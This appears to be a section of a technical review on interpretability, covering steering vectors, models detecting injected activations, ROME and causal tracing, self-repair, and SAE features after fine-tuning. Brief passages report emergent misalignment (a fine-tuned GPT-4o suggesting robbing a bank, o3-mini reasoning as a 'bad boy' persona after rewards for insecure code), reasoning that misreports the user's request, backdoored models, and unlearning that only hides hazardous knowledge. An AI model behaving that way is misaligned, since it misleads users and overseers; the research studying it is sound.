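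*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a follow-up thesis, attributes part of the variation to the model's preference for particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B", even though the training data were balanced. If a steering vector partly encodes "answer A" as well as the behaviour it is named for, steering will look strong when "A" labels that behaviour and weak or reversed when "B" does.

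How well a behaviour could be steered also correlated strongly between the two models, which suggests that the variation depended more on the dataset than on the model. When Tan and colleagues added instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, the effects were smaller. Vectors carried over best when the model already showed the behaviour without steering, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use steering to produce a behaviour the model normally lacks.

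*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering worked better when the activation differences from individual training pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the training activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated.

The first sign is easy to understand geometrically. Scale every difference to length one, and let c be the average cosine similarity between pairs of them. With N differences, the squared length of their mean is

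(1 + (N − 1)c) / N

which is close to c when N is large. The average cosine similarity between a single difference and the mean direction is therefore about √c. If c is 0.64, it is 0.8, and the vector resembles most of its examples. If c is 0.04, it is only 0.2. The recipe still returns a vector in that case, but the vector describes hardly any of the pairs it came from. The paper concludes that steering is unreliable when no coherent direction represents the behaviour. Researchers can check this before they steer, at almost no cost, though the check can't tell them whether a coherent direction stands for the behaviour or for a token such as "A".

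### Can a model detect the edit?

The later layers may also respond to the presence of an edit, regardless of the concept. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told several Claude models that a "thought" might be injected into their activations and asked whether they detected one. To make the vector for each of 50 random words, Lindsey took the activation for a request to talk about that word and subtracted the average for other words. A trial succeeded only if the answer was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning the word, and identified the concept.

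With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. The production models gave no false positives in 100 trials without an injection. An injection might simply make "yes" more likely, so Lindsey also tested injections with unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no". The injections did not increase "yes" answers. Random vectors had an effect only when they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the usual strength. At that length, the model reported an injection in 9 of 100 trials. Reversed concept vectors worked about as well as the originals at strength 4, but the words the model named showed no pattern.

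The model did not report most injections, but some of the unreported ones still affected its answer. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean was calm. Detection also depended on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, the share of affirmative answers rose from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of the 50 answers suggested awareness of the concept. Ordinary steering experiments don't warn the model, so explicit detection is probably rare in them.

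*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied how the open model Gemma3-27B detects injected concepts, using 500 concepts. The base model, which has had no training as an assistant, claimed to detect an injection about as often when there was none as when there was one.

| Gemma3-27B | Detection with an injection | Detection without one |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% |
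| Assistant | 10.8% | 0% |
| Assistant with its refusal direction ablated | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The last row also shows a side effect, since a direction described as controlling refusals affects whether the model reports an edit to its activations. The researchers attribute this to refusal training, which they say teaches models to deny having internal states.

They traced detection to two groups of features. The first group responds to many different injected directions, and it suppresses a second group that otherwise makes the model answer "no". A single direction that promotes "yes" can't explain detection. For 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, they injected the difference between the two concepts and then its exact opposite. Both injections triggered detection in 23.3% of these pairs, compared with 3.2% of pairs of concepts that the model usually missed.

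Opposite injections suggest a useful check on any steering effect. Let E(v) be the change in the output from adding v. It splits exactly into two parts:

E(v) = ½[E(v) − E(−v)] + ½[E(v) + E(−v)]

The effect of steering with v has one part that changes sign when v does, as the effect of a linear feature should, and another that stays the same. The first is half the difference between the effects of v and −v, and the second is half their sum. If v raises a score by 3 and −v raises it by 1, the parts are 1 and 2, so most of v's effect doesn't depend on the direction's sign. That part may come from a reaction to the edit or from ordinary curvature in the later layers, and it shouldn't count as evidence for the description of v.

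A model that reports an injection hasn't always detected it. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injections made Llama-3.1-8B more inclined to answer "yes", but the increase was just as large for questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater?", so the apparent detection was only a general shift towards agreement. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) asked models whether there had been no intervention, a change to the input or a change to the activations. It concludes that there is no evidence that the reports track changes to the activations specifically, and that models may only detect that something is irregular. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an internally caused irregularity can count as introspection, provided that the report depends on the internal state and doesn't merely translate the change into an answer.

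That dispute matters less for steering. If the later layers respond to a general irregularity, the output reflects more than the feature, whether or not the response counts as introspection.

A model can also detect more than its answers show. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model normally answered that nothing had been injected, but the logit lens showed clear signs of detection that weakened in the final layers. Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false positives. It still identified the injected concepts poorly. Its responses carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts had been injected, up from 0.61, while perfect identification of nine equally likely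 concepts would take about 3.17 bits.

*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) reports that open-weight reasoning models did not notice an edit to how they represent the user's request, and that their written reasoning then confidently misreported what the user had asked. An ordinary steering vector did not reproduce this, because making it strong enough to change the topic pushed the activations outside their natural distribution. Asking a model whether an edit affected it, or reading its reasoning, therefore cannot replace comparing its outputs with and without the edit.

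### Recovery in the middle of an answer

Some models return to the question while they are still being steered. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and academic topics while steering them with unrelated SAE latents. They set each latent's strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate a probability while amplifying a latent for body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying down, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then gave a mostly relevant explanation that scored 75.

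Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of steered responses, and the new attempt was better in about half of these, for a recovery rate of 3.8%. The four smaller models recovered in less than 1% of steered responses. None of the 7,892 responses without steering included a restart. Vectors built from Wikipedia text instead of SAE latents gave a similar recovery rate of 3.6%, so the effect isn't specific to SAEs. Recovery was most common at intermediate strengths, because weak steering left little to correct and strong steering made the text repetitive.

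A model can restart an answer without detecting the edit. McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic beginnings of such answers to the same model without steering. It restarted in 7.0 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% under steering. About 95% of those restarts succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering. Reading its own irrelevant text was evidently enough to prompt the correction, and continued steering made the correction harder.

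They then asked why the model stayed on topic after correcting itself. With steering on, continuations scored 8.7 for relevance with no prepared text, and 30.4 after a relevant passage as long as the model's correction. The model's actual corrections scored 54.5. Relevant text in the context therefore explains about half of the improvement. The rest could come from an internal response to the steering, or from the wording of the correction, which may help more than a generic passage. If the comparison included only successful corrections, as the paper's definition of recovery implies, selection would also explain some of the gap.

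Some evidence suggests that particular latents contribute to recovery. McKenzie and colleagues found 26 latents that distinguished answers matched to their questions from mismatched ones. Setting these to zero reduced the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, whereas ablating random latents with similar activity gave a rate of 4.2%. They decline to call the 26 latents off-topic detectors because the automatic labels are unreliable and about half of them are more active on relevant text.

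A prompt can change the rate much more. Telling the model to stop and get back on track if it drifted off-topic raised restarts from 7.4% to 31.7% and successful recoveries to 14.8%. Two tests of the same latent at the same strength can therefore give different results if only one system prompt encourages self-correction. The measure counts only explicit restarts, so it misses any silent recovery. A low steering score may mean the model drifted towards the concept and then corrected itself. Researchers can check this by scoring the text before and after the restart separately.

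## Editing experiments: does locating a behaviour show where to change it?

Steering lasts only for the run in which it is applied, so a developer who wants to change a model's answer permanently has to change its weights. Researchers have used localisation to choose which of the model's billions of weights to edit, and have also taken a successful edit as confirmation that they had located the behaviour correctly. Evidence for one of these inferences is not evidence for the other.

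### Tracing a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing together with the weight edit ROME. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the noisy run. In each restored run, the researchers keep the noise but put back the clean activation at one token and layer, and they repeat this for every token and layer. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns:

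(restored − noisy) / (clean − noisy)

If a restored run gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.47, the tracing effect would be 0.469 / 0.922, or about 0.51. A single MLP layer has little effect on its own, so researchers usually restore the outputs of five or ten neighbouring layers together, which makes the location somewhat less precise.

Meng and colleagues traced how GPT-2 XL, an old model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls 1,000 facts. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the original hidden state at layer 15 on the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

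Meng and colleagues then restored states while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their noisy values. Restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, while restoring higher layers helped about as much as before. This suggests that MLPs in the middle layers add the fact to the residual stream while the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies it to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of these middle layers could store any fact equally well.

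### Writing a new fact into the weights

To make the model answer "Paris", ROME changes one matrix in one MLP layer:

1. It computes a key k for the subject by placing "Space Needle" after 50 short random texts and averaging the layer's hidden activations at the subject's last token.
2. It uses gradient descent to find a value v that makes "Paris" probable when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to the original.
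3. It changes the layer's output matrix W so that k produces v:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The matrix C, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text, describes the keys the layer normally receives. Including its inverse reduces the damage to other stored facts.

For a small example, let W and C both be the two-by-two identity matrix, k = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (2, 0.8). The formula gives

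```
W′ =  1.84   1.12
      0      1
```

and W′k = (2, 0.8), as intended. A subject whose key is (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to k, gets the same output as before. But a subject with the key (1, 0) now gets (1.84, 0) instead of (1, 0), so the edit also affects subjects with similar keys.

After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time on one benchmark. Meng and colleagues also found that the edits carried over to other wordings and left other subjects mostly unchanged, and they took these results as confirmation that middle MLP layers store facts. ROME's second step weakens that argument, because gradient descent chooses v for its effect on the final answer. The edit can therefore work at any layer whose output can still change that answer, whether or not the original fact was stored there. Fine-tuning one layer gave the new answer 99.6% of the time on the same benchmark,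 so a high success rate is not specific to methods based on ROME's account of memory.

### 652 facts in GPT-J

Hase and colleagues tested the link between tracing and editing one fact at a time. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completed correctly. They edited each fact separately at nine layers, and scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

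(after − before) / (1 − before)

An edit that raises "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.97 scores 0.95 / 0.98, or about 0.97.

Facts with a strong tracing effect at a layer were generally not easier to change there, although they should be if localisation shows where to edit. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. In a regression across all layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

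The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. Most of the 94.7% therefore probably comes from the last layer's poor results, and the other layers left little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing did only slightly better when Hase and colleagues scored the edits on paraphrased prompts, a harder measure. There, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, and tracing added 2.4 percentage points.

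Hase and colleagues looked separately at 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. This tested another possible explanation, that facts are spread over so many layers that an edit to any layer changes part of the fact. Tracing added 0.2 points for these facts. Correlations were also near zero when they replaced tracing with a method that sets activations to zero.

They then changed the editing task to make it more like tracing. The table shows the most variance that tracing explained beyond what the layer already explained, across ROME and three other editing methods. In the example prompt, the model has to name the country where the Autonomous University of Madrid is located.

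| Task | Goal of the edit | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Answer "Sweden" | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Give the answer from the noisy run | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Answer "Spain" despite noise on the subject | 3.2 points |

Fact forcing is the only task in which stronger tracing effects were clearly associated with more successful edits. It uses the same noisy input as tracing, which puts the model in a state that no ordinary prompt produces. Even in this task, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

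To explain why tracing and editing answer different questions, Hase and colleagues suggested that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". This is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture about the middle layers, which already implied that tracing could not identify the best one. Makelov and colleagues' dormant directions are another possible explanation.

The best layer also depends on what the edit should preserve. For example, editing an island's location can make the model treat the island as a university campus. Editing later layers generally caused less of this kind of damage, while editing early-to-middle layers worked better for changing the answer.

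Causal tracing may still have helped researchers choose which kind of component and which token to edit. ROME works better at the subject's last token than at other tokens, as the average tracing results suggested. Its default layer in GPT-J also came from those averages. Users now often take such defaults from a software library. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, used a library's default layer for ROME and skipped causal tracing.

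### Masked diffusion models

Later work shows that tracing and editing agree more closely in some models than in others. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked tokens using the text on both sides, instead of predicting one token after another. They edited them with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads the change over several layers.

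Tracing again pointed to early-to-middle MLP layers at the subject's last token. In the model LLaDA, layers with larger average tracing effects were also better to edit, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits still worked well in later layers where the tracing effect had fallen.

Park and Jo also located the facts in Dream using gradients and by setting MLP outputs to zero. Each method had a correlation of 0.98 with tracing, so the low figure doesn't mean that tracing had failed. Edits also worked well outside the layers that all three methods showed were contributing to recall.

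LLaDA's 0.98 doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues either. They asked whether a fact with an unusual trace needs an edit in an unusual place. The 0.98 can't show this because it compares averages across layers, and the tracing and editing experiments used different facts. Park and Jo themselves chose where to edit by trying every block of four neighbouring layers on 500 facts.

Tracing can also lead researchers to edit the wrong token. In DiffuGPT-m, a smaller diffusion model, the tracing effect was strongest at the subject's first token, but edits there succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 91% at the last token.

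A failed edit is equally weak evidence that the location was wrong. Edits to LLaDA succeeded 92% of the time when the new answer was one token long, but only 27% when it was four tokens long. In one case the target was "trance" and the model produced "dance". MEMIT optimised the edit with the whole answer masked, but LLaDA generates an answer in steps, so later steps start with part of the answer already filled in.

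Park and Jo then included partly filled answers in the optimisation and edited the same layers as before. Success on four-token answers rose from 27% to 73%. The new procedure also used more optimisation steps, but the extra steps alone raised success to only 39%. Most of the failure therefore came from how they had computed the edit, not from where they had made it.

### Sign errors in mathematics

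*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) reports a steering experiment that compares locating an error with controlling it across models. The experiment studied solutions that go wrong because the model writes one wrong plus or minus sign. In one case, Qwen-2.5-72B calculated every product correctly but wrote a minus where the method required a plus, and answered 323 instead of 83.

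The researchers tested five open models, now well behind the frontier, on determinants of four-by-four matrices and integration by parts. They replayed each solution up to the sign and used the logit lens to measure the written sign's logit minus the other sign's at every layer. In 70 to 100% of the errors, depending on the model and task, this difference peaked in the last quarter of the layers. Correct solutions mostly showed the same pattern.

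They then subtracted one "minus" direction at the layers that contributed most to the sign. In new cases where the model had written a minus in a wrong solution, this changed the sign 4 to 93% of the time, depending on the model and task. The highest figure comes from only 14 cases. The table shows the results for determinants, including some cases from the batch used to set up the experiment.

| Model | Errors with a late peak | Minus changed in wrong solutions | Minus changed in correct solutions | Plus changed in correct solutions |
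|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 39% | 59% | 10% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 34% | 63% | 79% |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | 3% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 35% | 95% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 28% | 42% | 0% |

Phi-4 had the largest share of late decisions but hardly responded to steering. Random directions of the same size changed only 1 of 923 signs across the whole experiment, so the effects in the other models were specific to the steering direction. In Llama and Qwen, subtracting that direction removed correct minus signs as well as wrong ones but left correct plus signs unchanged (last two columns), so it is better described as "minus" than as "sign error".

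Agarwal and colleagues fixed 29 predictions before scoring the new cases, and 23 were right. They correctly predicted that Phi-4 would resist, but they had already been able to study an earlier batch of 1,000 cases, on which they report some interventions. The Phi-4 prediction is therefore not evidence that location alone can predict which models will resist.

Whether Phi-4 counts as the best-localised model depends on the definition. Its sign decision nearly always came late, but about 15 layers contributed to it, compared with a handful in the other models. A measure of how concentrated the contributions were would have ranked Phi-4 low and might have given some warning. When Phi-4 chose the wrong sign, that sign also led the right one by a median of 17.8 logits, making it roughly 50 million times as probable. An intervention can act on the correct direction and still be far too weak to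 reverse such a lead.

Agarwal and colleagues also suggest that the type of layer predicts steerability. They expect layers that always push towards minus to respond to subtraction, and layers that strengthen whichever sign the model has already chosen to resist it. Their own results don't fit this well, because Llama's main layer is of the second type and Llama was the most steerable model on integration by parts. The number of contributing layers and the size of the lead seem to explain steerability better.

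### Self-repair and the two inferences

Removing the minus direction from any one layer had almost no effect on the sign, except at Llama's final layers. In Llama, on determinants, removing it from five layers together lowered the wrong sign's lead by 4.25 logits. If the researchers had removed it from only one layer at a time, they could have concluded that most of these layers were irrelevant.

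One reason this can happen is self-repair, in which later layers compensate for an ablated component. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied it in a 7-billion-parameter language model in *The Hydra Effect*. They replaced the output of attention layer 18 with its output on other prompts. Attention layer 20 then contributed more to the original answer, and several late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, lowered it less.

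McGrath and colleagues distinguish a component's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the answer's logit, from its total effect, which includes the response of all later layers. For most prompts and layers, ablation lowered the logit by less than the direct effect, even though it could also have disrupted later layers. The later layers were making up for part of the loss. Dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, can't explain this repair because the model was trained without it.

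An example with two components, A and B, is enough to show the consequences. Suppose a model answers correctly whenever the right answer's lead over the wrong one is positive, and this lead is the sum of the outputs of A and B. On a certain prompt, A outputs 3. B, which comes later in the model, outputs 0.8 × (3 − A) if A's output falls below 3, and zero otherwise.

| Intervention | Output of A | Output of B | Lead |
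|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Ablate A | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Ablate B | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Ablate both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change A's output to −3 | −3 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| Change B's output to −5 | 3 | −5 | −2 |

A supplies the whole lead in the unmodified model, but ablating it reduces the lead by only 0.6 because B partly compensates. If B compensated fully, ablating A wouldn't change the lead, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model didn't use A. Measuring A's direct effect or ablating both components would prevent this mistake. B is a hidden pathway because it contributes nothing to the lead until someone changes A.

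The last two rows are counterexamples to both inferences. A is the correct location, but reversing its output doesn't change the answer because B offsets most of the edit. The answer would change only if A's output fell below −12. Editing B does change the answer, even though B normally contributes nothing, so comparing the two edits would wrongly suggest that the behaviour is located in B.

The inference from a successful edit to a location is the less supported of the two. An edit can work at any place with a route to the output, and every layer has one through the residual stream. ROME scored high at eight of the nine layers that Hase and colleagues tested, which fits this explanation. If each success showed where a fact was stored, the fact would be stored in nearly all of those layers. A successful edit does show that the model's answer can be changed from that place.

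Locating a behaviour doesn't reliably show where to change it, but it can provide a useful starting point. Facts often respond well to edits in early-to-middle MLP layers at the subject's last token, and four of the five models in the sign experiment responded to changes at the layers that contributed most. However, the location doesn't show how large the lead is, how many other components support it, or how later layers will react to the edit. A probe can also read a property accurately from directions that have little effect on the output.

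### Predicting an edit from a small trial

A weak version of the intervention can supply some of this missing information. In *Predictive Memory Localization*, Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, using 3,000 questions. For each question, they built directions from statements of the right answer and of a wrong one, then steered in both directions at strengths of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5. They measured how much the model's preference between the two answers changed, and checked whether steering damaged its answers on related questions and on general knowledge.

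The task was to predict the results at the two higher strengths. The score is the probability that a forecast ranks a case where an effect occurred above one where it did not, so guessing gives 0.5. The table averages this score over eight outcomes, including the intended change, each kind of damage, and a change without damage.

| Information used for the forecast | New questions | New datasets |
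|---|---|---|
| Original preferences and details of the test | 0.686 | 0.645 |
| The same, plus static localisation | 0.688 | 0.644 |
| The same, plus the trial at strength 0.1 instead | 0.848 | 0.841 |

Static localisation here means measures taken without an intervention, such as how well a direction separates the two kinds of statement. Jing and colleagues did not include causal tracing, so the comparison doesn't show that a trial would beat tracing by the same margin. The trial also has a natural advantage because it is the same intervention at a lower strength, so its results should be at least somewhat informative about the effects at two and a half or five times that strength. Still, it requires only two extra settings per direction, and its advantage over static localisation was similar in two other small models.

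Most of the directions had little effect, so there was little to predict. The best type clearly changed the intended preference in 13.1% of cases, compared with 9.5% for random directions.

In a small test on 100 new questions, Jing and colleagues used the forecasts to choose a strength or to leave the model alone. Compared with using a fixed strength, this reduced damage to related answers from 6.0% to 1.8% of cases when suppressing an answer, and from 5.2% to 2.2% when strengthening one. Based on the forecasts, they left the model alone in 45% of suppression cases and 39% of strengthening cases. Compared with never intervening, only suppression had a clear benefit, which was small.

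These results concern the model's preference between two given answers. When the model wrote freely, steering often changed the text but did not reliably turn wrong answers into right ones. The steering trials were also a weak guide to the effects of ROME edits to the same model's weights. Jing and colleagues' test of ROME was too small to be conclusive, but someone planning a weight edit would be safer testing one than relying on a steering trial.

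## Fine-tuning studies: do features keep their meaning when weights change?

ROME changes one matrix to replace one fact, whereas fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, including those that produce a feature and those that respond to it. Researchers still often reuse feature descriptions from the original model, because describing thousands of features again takes a lot of work. Some features seem to keep their meaning after short fine-tuning, but the usual comparisons make it hard to tell how many do.

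### Four ways to compare a feature

The comparison that takes the least compute is to train an SAE on the original model, freeze it, and run it on activations from the original and fine-tuned models. Any change in a latent's strength must then come from the model, but that change can mean several things. Suppose an image model represents ladders along the direction (1, 0), and an SAE has one latent, "ladder", that measures the activation along that direction. The table shows four possible results of fine-tuning, all for the same picture of a ladder.

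| What fine-tuning did | Activation | Latent's strength | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Weakened the ladder feature | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | 0 |
| Moved the ladder feature to a new direction | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Put fire trucks on the same direction | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

The latent drops to 0.6 both when the feature weakens and when it moves, although the model still represents ladders as strongly as before if the feature has only moved. The reconstruction error distinguishes these two cases. Neither measurement changes in the last row, where the latent has also become active on fire trucks, so a researcher will notice the change only by testing the latent on fire trucks without ladders. A description can therefore stop being accurate even when the fit is perfect, and a worse fit doesn't show that the model has lost a concept.

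A new SAE trained on the fine-tuned model will fit that model, but its latents have to be matched to the old ones, because latent 500 in the new SAE has nothing to do with latent 500 in the old one. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) shows that some latents do not reliably reappear when SAE training is repeated from a different random start, so a latent with no match in the new SAE may be missing by chance. These unstable latents tend to respond to punctuation and fragments of words, and their descriptions are less accurate. The disappearance of a well-described conceptual latent would therefore be stronger evidence that fine-tuning changed the model. A second SAE trained on the original model would show how many latents go missing without any fine-tuning. Researchers can also continue training the old SAE on the new activations, which keeps the numbering but can cause each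 latent to drift away from its description.

Researchers can also compare the original and fine-tuned models without an SAE by running both on the same text, subtracting one set of activations from the other, and interpreting the difference. An average difference shows what fine-tuning added overall, but not whether an old feature now responds to new inputs.

Single neurons are easier to match, since each neuron in the fine-tuned model has a counterpart in the original. But fine-tuning can change both the weights that determine when a neuron activates and the vector it adds to the residual stream. If the vector stays the same but the neuron activates on different text, a description based on its output still holds, while one based on the text that activates it does not.

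All four comparisons concern what a feature responds to or which direction it points in. Researchers would have to intervene on both models to find out whether the feature still has the same effect.

### Features that kept their effect

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns narrow bad behaviour also behaves badly on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in one field at a time. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, the model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

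They had trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's activations for pre-training text, and they kept it fixed. They then took these steps:

1. They asked the original and the fine-tuned models 44 questions, and ranked latents by how much their average activation had risen across nine misaligned models.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 latents.
3. They kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while at most 10% of the answers were incoherent.
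4. They subtracted the directions of those ten latents in the misaligned models.

Adding the directions made the original model misaligned, and subtracting them suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. One latent, which the paper calls the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model examined. Its average increase in activation on a single question was enough to distinguish the paper's misaligned models from its aligned ones. Some support for the "persona" description also comes from a different model, OpenAI's o3-mini. After reinforcement learning rewarded it for insecure code, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy" persona.

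This is good evidence that these directions kept their effect, but not that the average latent did, because the ten were selected from 2.1 million for exactly this kind of effect. The result could also be explained by fine-tuning mostly adding one nearly constant vector to the activations. Subtracting any direction close to that vector would then undo part of the training, and adding the direction to the original model would imitate it. The direction's effect would still be stable, because the later layers would respond to it much as before. To find out whether the latent is still active on the same texts, researchers would also need to collect activating texts from the fine-tuned models.

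Fine-tuning can also give an unchanged direction a new effect. Adding a certain direction from Llama-3.1-8B to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model derived from it, makes the reasoning model backtrack and reconsider earlier steps. Adding the same direction to Llama-3.1-8B itself does not, so steering only the original model would not have revealed this effect.

In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume that latents keep their concepts after fine-tuning, citing an earlier observation that they usually do, and use one SAE for the model before and after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a mathematics dataset of 817 examples. The 100 latents that changed most accounted for 25% of the total change. When they instead put worked solutions in the original model's prompt, 57 of the 100 latents that changed most were also among the top 100 after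 fine-tuning.

We would expect this overlap if the latents had kept their meaning. But a latent that is strongly active on mathematics could appear on both lists regardless, because it has more room to change than one that is almost never active. Zhang and colleagues also found that setting the most-changed latents to zero quickly destroyed performance in mathematics, while zeroing random latents did not. Latents with activity similar to the most-changed ones would have been a better control than random ones, because most latents are inactive on any given token and zeroing them changes nothing.

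They use the prompt-based list to forecast which subjects fine-tuning will affect, by measuring how strongly the listed latents respond to each subject. The forecast's correlation with the actual change in performance was above 0.7 in three models. It may well help someone choose training data, but it doesn't test the assumption because it uses activations only from the original model.

The results for neurons are similar. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base version, using models deliberately given backdoors, emergent misalignment or hidden preferences. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* had reached the related conclusion that fine-tuning on small artificial tasks rarely altered a model's underlying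 capabilities.

When fine-tuning reuses a neuron, a description of what the neuron adds is more likely to stay accurate than a description of when it is active, because a backdoor makes an old behaviour appear in response to a new trigger. Shone and Dunlap also report that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so the components behind a behaviour can remain after it disappears from the model's answers.

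### Why narrowly trained models can mislead

Many of these results come from models fine-tuned on a single narrow topic. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that such training leaves traces in a model's activations even when the model processes text unrelated to the topic. They studied 33 fine-tuned models, including some trained on false claims about baking and one that acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers.

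For each model, the researchers ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through the original and fine-tuned versions and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. To interpret a difference, they inserted it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a token and noted which tokens the model produced. For the cat model, these included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". They also used the difference to steer the model. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered cat model began with a "cozy cat coffee".

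An AI agent with access to these results identified the general aim of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only question the models. It was more than 30 times better at identifying specific details.

Minder and colleagues suspect the mark is a form of overfitting to what all the training examples have in common. When they ablated it, the models got worse on the fine-tuning data and better on unrelated data. Mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the mark, though some models then learned the intended behaviour less well.

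Narrow fine-tuning can shift activations by the same amount on every text, which can distort a comparison of features. For example, a "baking" latent might have strength max(0, x − 2), where x is 5 on texts about baking and 0 on other texts, so its strength is 3 on baking texts and 0 on others. If fine-tuning adds 3 to x on every text, the strength becomes 6 on baking texts and 1 on others. The latent then seems to have lost its meaning, although the gap in x between baking and other texts is still 5. A method that seems good at finding what fine-tuning changed may also be relying on this shift, which broader training wouldn't cause.

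This doubt applies to both the persona features and the neuron comparisons. They may describe narrow fine-tuning correctly but still be a poor guide to chat training, which covers many topics at once. Minder and colleagues say they can't rule out further artefacts even after mixing in other data.

### Latents that change when activations seem not to

The case for drift starts with a contrast between activations and SAE latents in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026). Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks, using 50 examples for tool calls and 2,000 for each of the other three. Chopra measured the cosine similarity between activations before fine-tuning and at the end of training, then passed both sets through a frozen SAE with about 262,000 latents and compared the latents in the same way.

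| Fine-tuning task | Activations, layer 7 | Latents, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical relations between sentences | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calls | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that the activations appear stable while their meaning changes substantially. Because the SAE was frozen, Chopra treats every change in the latents as a real change in the representation. The latents did change because the activations changed, but part of the contrast between the two columns comes from their different scales.

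If two vectors of equal length have a cosine of 0.960, the difference between them is still 28% as long as either one. Activations also tend to share a large common component, which keeps their cosine high even when their other components differ. For example, the activations (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99. The SAE subtracts a learned constant vector before it computes the latents. If that vector is (10, 0, 0), the remainders are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and their cosine is 0. The SAE's thresholds can amplify small changes further. With a threshold of 1, a latent switches off when its input falls from 1.05 to 0.95.

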